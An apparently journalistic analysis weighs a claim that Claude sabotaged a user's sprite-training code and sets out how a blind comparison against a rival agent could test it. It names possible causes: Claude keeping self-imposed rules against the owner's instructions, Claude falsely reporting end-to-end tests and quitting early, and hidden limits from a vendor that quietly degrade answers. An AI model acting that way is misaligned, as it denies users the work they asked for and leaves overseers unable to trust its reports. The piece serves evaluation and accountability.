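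Each agent would get the same written brief, the same captioned sprites and the same type of graphics card. The brief should name the layers to train, because "text conditioning" can mean more than one thing. It should also require a cache, give the proportions of each image size, and specify which existing model to start from, if any. It shouldn't mention sabotage, Anthropic or competitors. KIberblick also recommends starting every run in a fresh session and keeping file names and comments in the checking code neutral. A folder called "claude_sabotage_test", for example, would reveal the purpose of the experiment to the agent.

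The two programs may count steps differently, so the tester should not simply give both the same number. The tester could save each model twice, once after it has processed a fixed number of pictures and again after 24 hours on the card. The first copies can be used to compare how well the programs train, and the second to compare them with the speed of their code included. The agents should also have plenty of time to write the programs, because the 20-minute limit affected Du's first result.

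If a build crashes or a check doesn't finish, the tester should report that separately. Zafar says most agent setups he has seen treat an unfinished check as a pass.

The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and decides when it stops, also matters. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the harness could make a model use up to 40 times as much text per solved task, while pass rates differed by no more than eight percentage points. Arjmandi compared Anthropic's harness with a neutral one on an older Claude model, Opus 4.8, and found almost no difference on average. Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse on tasks in existing projects and about 24 points better on contest problems, but Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the data, so it needs another test. For the sprites, it would be simplest to run both models in the same harness. Using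 each company's own harness would compare two products, not only two models.

One build per agent isn't enough to compare them. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reports on a Shandong University study in which rerunning the same setup changed the outcome on a median of 13% of the hardest tasks.

The tester would pair each Claude build with a Neon build and generate sprites from both, with the same clean-up code and with captions and seeds chosen in advance. People who know pixel art would compare the sprites without knowing which agent wrote which program, and choose one winner per pairing. A hundred good sprites from one build would still count as one result, because a single lucky choice in the program could improve all of them.

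If the agents are equally good and there are no ties, Claude will lose a single pairing half the time. It will lose all five of five pairings with a probability of

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32

or about 3%. The tester has to name Claude as the suspect beforehand, because the chance that one agent or the other loses all five is twice as high, at 1 in 16. Even losing at least four of five is fairly ordinary, since an equally good agent will do that almost one time in five.

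Five pairings take little work but can miss a real difference. In the table below, the last column assumes Neon is clearly better, winning 80% of pairings in the long run.

| Pairings | Losses that count against Claude | Chance if the agents are equal | Chance if Neon wins 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 3% | 33% |
| 10 | 8 or more | 5% | 68% |
| 20 | 15 or more | 2% | 80% |

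With five pairings, the test would therefore miss even this large advantage two times in three, whereas twenty pairings would detect it four times in five and produce fewer false alarms. If each build trains for 24 hours on a GPU rented at $2 an hour, five pairings cost $480 and twenty cost $1,920, plus the cost of running the agents, which is a lot for one artist but very little for Anthropic.

The rerun also needs a neutral task that is equally difficult but unrelated to AI. A program that simulates water for a game would work, because it can have a long list of instructions, run for hours on a graphics card and produce pictures for people to judge. If Claude loses about as often on that task, it's probably the weaker programmer for this sort of job. If it loses only when the program trains a model, it has a particular problem with machine learning.

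Showing that Claude loses more often on sprites than on water would take more builds than showing that Neon is better at sprites. Suppose Claude loses 15 of 20 sprite pairings and 10 of 20 water pairings. The gap is 25 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 29. With 40 pairings per task and the same loss rates, the margin would fall to just over 20 points, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

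Even if Claude did worse at machine learning in particular, that wouldn't have to be sabotage, because it might just be less skilled at it. Testing Opus 5.5 alongside Fable 5.2 would help narrow down the cause. If only Fable did badly, an obvious possible cause would be the limits Anthropic built into it in training, even though the company says they shouldn't affect this kind of work. If Opus 5.5 did just as badly, the cause would probably be something else, and it would make sense to look for it in the logs from all those builds.

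## Anthropic's past limits on AI research and its denial

Anthropic limited Claude's help with AI research twice in 2026. In June it weakened some of Fable 5's answers without telling users. In November it held back some of Fable 5.2's skills during training and announced this at launch. Many readers of Astropulse's post knew about one or both limits, and it's reasonable to ask whether either could have spoiled his sprites.

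### The hidden limits of June 2026

Fable 5 came out on 9 June. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, plus extra safeguards. If someone asked for help with a dangerous topic in cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5 openly passed the request to a weaker model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that, according to a paragraph in the 319-page system card, Fable 5 would answer requests about cutting-edge AI development itself, but less well than it could and without the user knowing.

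The passage, which Willison posted on 10 June, named three methods and gave three examples of the work it targeted: building pretraining pipelines (the programs for the first and largest stage of training a language model), training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

- **Prompt modification** changes a request before the model reads it, so the model may answer a different question from the one the user typed.
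- **Steering vectors** are lists of numbers that the company adds to the model's internal activity as it works, pushing it towards or away from some behaviour.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)** trains a small set of extra numbers that alter a finished model, which the company can then switch on for selected requests.

Steering multiplies a vector by a chosen strength and adds the result to the model's internal numbers. If two of those numbers are (0.4, 1.0), the vector is (0.5, −1.0) and the strength is 0.6, the new values are (0.7, 0.4), and the model continues from those. PEFT also takes few resources because it adds few numbers. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million numbers, and a common form of PEFT might add only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A company can therefore keep one large model and give it several different behaviours.

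Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for the two models that it worried about helping other developers build equally risky systems without matching safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Hiding the limit presumably also made it harder to get around, since a user who is refused can rephrase the request or go elsewhere.

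In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limits could still have affected a large share of those organisations' requests. If the organisations made up exactly 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, the share would have been 30%. AI developers probably send much more traffic than average, which would lower the share.

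Some of Anthropic's usual allies, as well as its critics, objected immediately. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, described the policy as "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that safety was a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding others back. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined Claude telling a medical researcher, "I'm becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part". His example went beyond the policy, since most medical AI isn't frontier language-model development, but a researcher in that position would have had no way to check.

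Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had built much of its public identity on putting safety first, and that it had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month. The concealment upset people more than the limit itself.

Anthropic backed down on 10 June. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported the same apology and a promise to make the safeguards visible, as Willison (2026) noted the next day. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

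On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card to describe the new arrangement. In Claude's apps, a request that triggered the safeguard went to Opus 4.8, the latest Opus model at the time, and the user was notified. Developers who connected their own software to Claude had the request blocked and were told why, unless they had chosen an automatic fallback. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms while Anthropic refined the detection.

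Anthropic's own tests give some idea of how much visible fallbacks reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5. These figures cover all the safeguards, and the cybersecurity ones probably account for most of the fallbacks. Interruptions in one attempt out of five are annoying, but they reduced the score by less than four points, and the user could see them happen.

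### The limit trained into Fable 5.2

Anthropic's launch post of 9 November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), presents the new models as better at coding, reasoning and vision. In a passage that Breunig quotes, it also says that the company took steps in training to limit the research skills most likely to speed up AI development. The new models perform at about the level of Opus 5.5 in kernel optimisation and in improving language-model architectures.

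Anthropic wrote that it had made sure the changes didn't affect coding by agents, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research, and that it doesn't alter these skills while the model answers users. Requests on a few topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, still visibly fall back to another model, which is now Opus 5.

| | June limits on Fable 5 | Limit on Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
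| What it weakens | Answers to requests that look like frontier language-model development | Skills such as kernel optimisation and improving language-model architectures |
| When it acts | While the finished model answers | During training |
| Whom it affects | Users whose requests set it off | Everyone who uses the model |
| What Anthropic told users | It described the policy in the system card but didn't mark affected answers | It announced the limit in the launch post |

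Fable 5.2 doesn't warn users each time they ask for a kernel, so a customer who never read the launch post may not know about the limit. But Anthropic isn't withholding a better answer, because the model didn't acquire the extra skill. Customers who know about the limit can take it into account when choosing a model. KIberblick points out that anyone paying extra for Fable 5.2 to optimise kernels is wasting the money.

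A limit of this kind is also easier for outsiders to measure. Anyone can give Fable 5.2 kernel tasks and publish the score, and other customers should get about the same performance. A June-style limit might not affect a public test but still weaken a real project that looked more like frontier work. Breunig cites a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scores lower than the Chinese model GLM-5.3. This fits what Anthropic announced, though a low score can't show how much of the weakness was deliberate.

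KIberblick doubts that Anthropic can rule out effects on work that customers regard as ordinary machine learning. The skills overlap, so a model that has learned less about making graphics chips run quickly might also be slower to notice waste in a training program.

### Arbus's two replies

Edwin Arbus first answered on 25 November, the day after Schirano's post and the day before Astropulse's. In the reply that Pearl quotes, he wrote, "Hm, we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time." He then mentioned the limit on Fable 5.2. His statement was in the present tense, so it didn't conflict with what Anthropic had done in June, but anyone who remembered June would have noticed that he left it out.

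In a longer post on 27 November, he denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work and said that mistakes found by other agents weren't sabotage. He acknowledged that Anthropic had used invisible safeguards on some language-model research during Fable 5's first two days. KIberblick reports that he called this a mistake, said Anthropic had reversed it on 10 June, and said the safeguards had since either blocked requests visibly or switched models with a notice. He blamed some of the current alarm on screenshots of the outdated system card. He also repeated that Anthropic had announced the Fable 5.2 limit at launch, and said the limit restricted the model's ability without silently sabotaging anyone's work.

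Arbus also attributed some of the complaints to what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which "Claude gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". He said the problem wasn't specific to machine learning and also occurred in Opus 5.5, which hadn't had Fable 5.2's training changes. Users could ask Claude to review its own rules and remove the unnecessary ones, and Anthropic was working to reduce the problem in future models.

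In KIberblick's German summary, Arbus attributes "many" reports to overcaution. The English text Pearl quotes is much more modest, with "some" preceded by "as far as we can tell". The accounts of Arbus's post give no figures for how often overcaution happens or how often it ruins a project.

Pearl, KIberblick and MadRobot do not report that Arbus or anyone else at Anthropic addressed Astropulse's sprite program. The remark about other agents finding mistakes would fit Neon's audit, but also any other AI audit. Arbus did ask affected users to send their session IDs, which Claude Code's status command displays, so that Anthropic could investigate individual cases.

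### Whether these causes would produce the faults

A limit like the one in June could affect Astropulse's project if the detection system flagged it by mistake. His model is an image model rather than a language model, but a program that loads captions, runs a text encoder and accumulates gradients looks somewhat like a small pretraining pipeline.

Prompt modification would then explain the broken instructions well, but it would not easily explain why, according to Astropulse, Claude's documentation didn't match the code. If the system removed his request for a cache before Claude read it, Claude would write a program that recomputed the embeddings because it hadn't seen the request. The same could happen to the instruction not to freeze the text conditioning. But Claude would also have written the documentation without seeing those requests, so it should have matched the code.

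He could check for this in the original session by asking Claude to quote his instructions about caching. If Claude couldn't find them even though his log showed he had sent them, that would be worth investigating. A correct quotation would be less informative, because the system might have altered only some requests.

Steering vectors and PEFT would more naturally make Claude worse in general. Anthropic disclosed in the revised system card that early prototypes of the June safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. The version it launched didn't increase the signs of distress. A clumsy limit like the prototypes would probably cause confusion throughout the work, especially in the difficult parts, and storing embeddings is one of the easy parts. Someone could train a PEFT add-on to introduce subtle, specific faults. The list of faults can't rule this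 out, but nothing on it suggests this happened.

The dates are a bigger problem for this explanation. The June limits lasted two days and applied to Fable 5, so they could have affected the sprite program only if Fable 5 wrote the relevant code on 9 or 10 June. The project's edit history would show whether it did. The limits can't explain an accusation about "every codebase" Claude touched, unless Astropulse did all of that work in the same two days. A hidden limit could still have been operating in November only if both the Fable 5.2 launch post and Arbus's first reply were false.

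The Fable 5.2 limit would be expected to cause weaker kernels and fewer good ideas for language-model designs, but not frozen caption layers. Leaving layers trainable takes no special research skill, and Astropulse had told Claude to do it.

The limit fits the faults that wasted time slightly better. A model with less skill at optimisation might overlook how much time it takes to call the text encoder at every step, or fail to see that it was repeating work during gradient accumulation. But he had asked for the cache, and weak optimisation skills matter much less when the owner asks for a specific improvement than when an agent has to find one by itself. Claude should also have performed at least roughly as well as Opus 5.5, which repaired a broken training program in every one of Du's sessions.

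This explanation also works only if Fable 5.2 wrote the code, and that model had been out for only 17 days when Astropulse posted. If he used Opus 5.5, the limit is irrelevant.

**Overcaution** fits the frozen conditioning best. If a memory shortage led Claude to freeze the caption layers, it might also have written itself a note to keep them frozen. Twenty edits later, Claude might still be following the note even though it had reduced memory use in other ways and the owner had told it to do the opposite. Avoiding large pictures could have started the same way. Claude might even have skipped the cache to avoid using out-of-date embeddings.

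Overcaution explains the repeated accumulation work less well. It might lead an agent to split batches into more groups than necessary, but it wouldn't normally lead it to process the same pictures several times. It also doesn't explain the documentation, unless Claude recorded its new rules somewhere else and forgot to update the description.

This explanation is too easy to apply, because someone can invent a rule that Claude might have made for itself to fit almost any departure from instructions. Pearl thinks Kozloski's timeline shows what overcaution might look like, and that account at least includes a self-imposed rule. The rules I just suggested for Astropulse's program are guesses. They would become evidence only if the log showed Claude writing them down before it made the edits.

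Asking Claude for its rules, as Arbus advises, can help get a project back on track, but it is a weak test of what went wrong, as is asking for an apology. An owner should save the original notes first, because deleting the unnecessary rules could also delete the best evidence for Anthropic's explanation.

Claude can give mistaken or false reports without any of these causes. In the June system card, Anthropic listed shortcomings it had seen in Mythos 5. In one case, Claude said it had tested some work end to end when it hadn't, and in another it reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. The examples came from comparing the model with human researchers, and Anthropic had no reason to weaken its own work. They make it easier to believe that Claude could describe Astropulse's program wrongly without any policy against him, though a customer would still be right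 to complain.

Kowalski suggests early quitting as another cause, citing the 63% of research tests that Mythos 5.2 abandoned without running an experiment. But quitting early would be more likely to leave an unfinished program than one with frozen layers.

### What the denial is worth

If Anthropic had deliberately trained Claude to spoil customers' work, some of its staff would know, and Arbus could ask them. His denial is therefore relevant to the accusation of a deliberate policy, but it is much weaker evidence about a habit that Claude might have picked up by accident.

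Even on the question of policy, the denial shouldn't change a neutral reader's mind much. Suppose an innocent company would always deny the charge, and a guilty one would deny it nine times in ten. A denial would then multiply the odds of innocence by 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. These numbers are invented, but an innocent company and a guilty one both have an obvious reason to deny the charge. Arbus works in communications, so he was presumably relying on colleagues for the technical facts.

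The denial that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work" doesn't, on its own, rule out what Anthropic did in June, because rewriting prompts and adding steering vectors both change what users get without training Claude to do anything. Anthropic called those measures "safeguards", while its critics called them sabotage. "Sabotage" was the better word for the affected answers, even though the policy was public.

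The reply of 25 November is more useful because it doesn't depend on that word. Arbus said that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research while Claude is serving users. Together, the two denials cover deliberate interference during and after training. A leaked document or a former employee could prove either one false. Neither is a promise that Claude will follow instructions or report its work accurately.

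Anthropic's denial was harder to believe after June because the company had already built a system that could weaken answers without the user noticing, and had been willing to release it. Until then, a developer who got bad code from Claude could reasonably assume it had made a mistake. Afterwards, the developer had no practical way to rule out that the answer had been deliberately weakened. Anthropic's reputation for openness had already suffered earlier in the year when, as Goldman recalls, it quietly changed Claude Code and developers complained that the tool got worse.

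The episode also contains some evidence in the company's favour. On the day it released the model, Anthropic published the policy that caused the outrage, and Gizmodo credited the company with being upfront in the system card about what it was trying to do. Anthropic withdrew the hidden part of the policy within two days. A secret campaign against small image models in November would differ in having a weaker motive and no disclosure.

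I think what happened in June justifies asking Anthropic for more than its word, but it is far from proving Astropulse's accusation. With his permission and session ID, the company could publish which models handled his requests, whether any safeguard was triggered, and whether the text that reached Claude matched what he had typed. He could compare that record with his own log, but he would still have to trust Anthropic about anything recorded only on its servers. An outside auditor with access to those servers could check that part.

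Anthropic doesn't appear to have published anything like this by early December. As of 28 November, KIberblick had found no official company statement apart from Arbus's posts, and Pearl's request for comment went unanswered. There is also no public sign of what Anthropic learned from the session IDs Arbus asked for, or whether Astropulse sent his.
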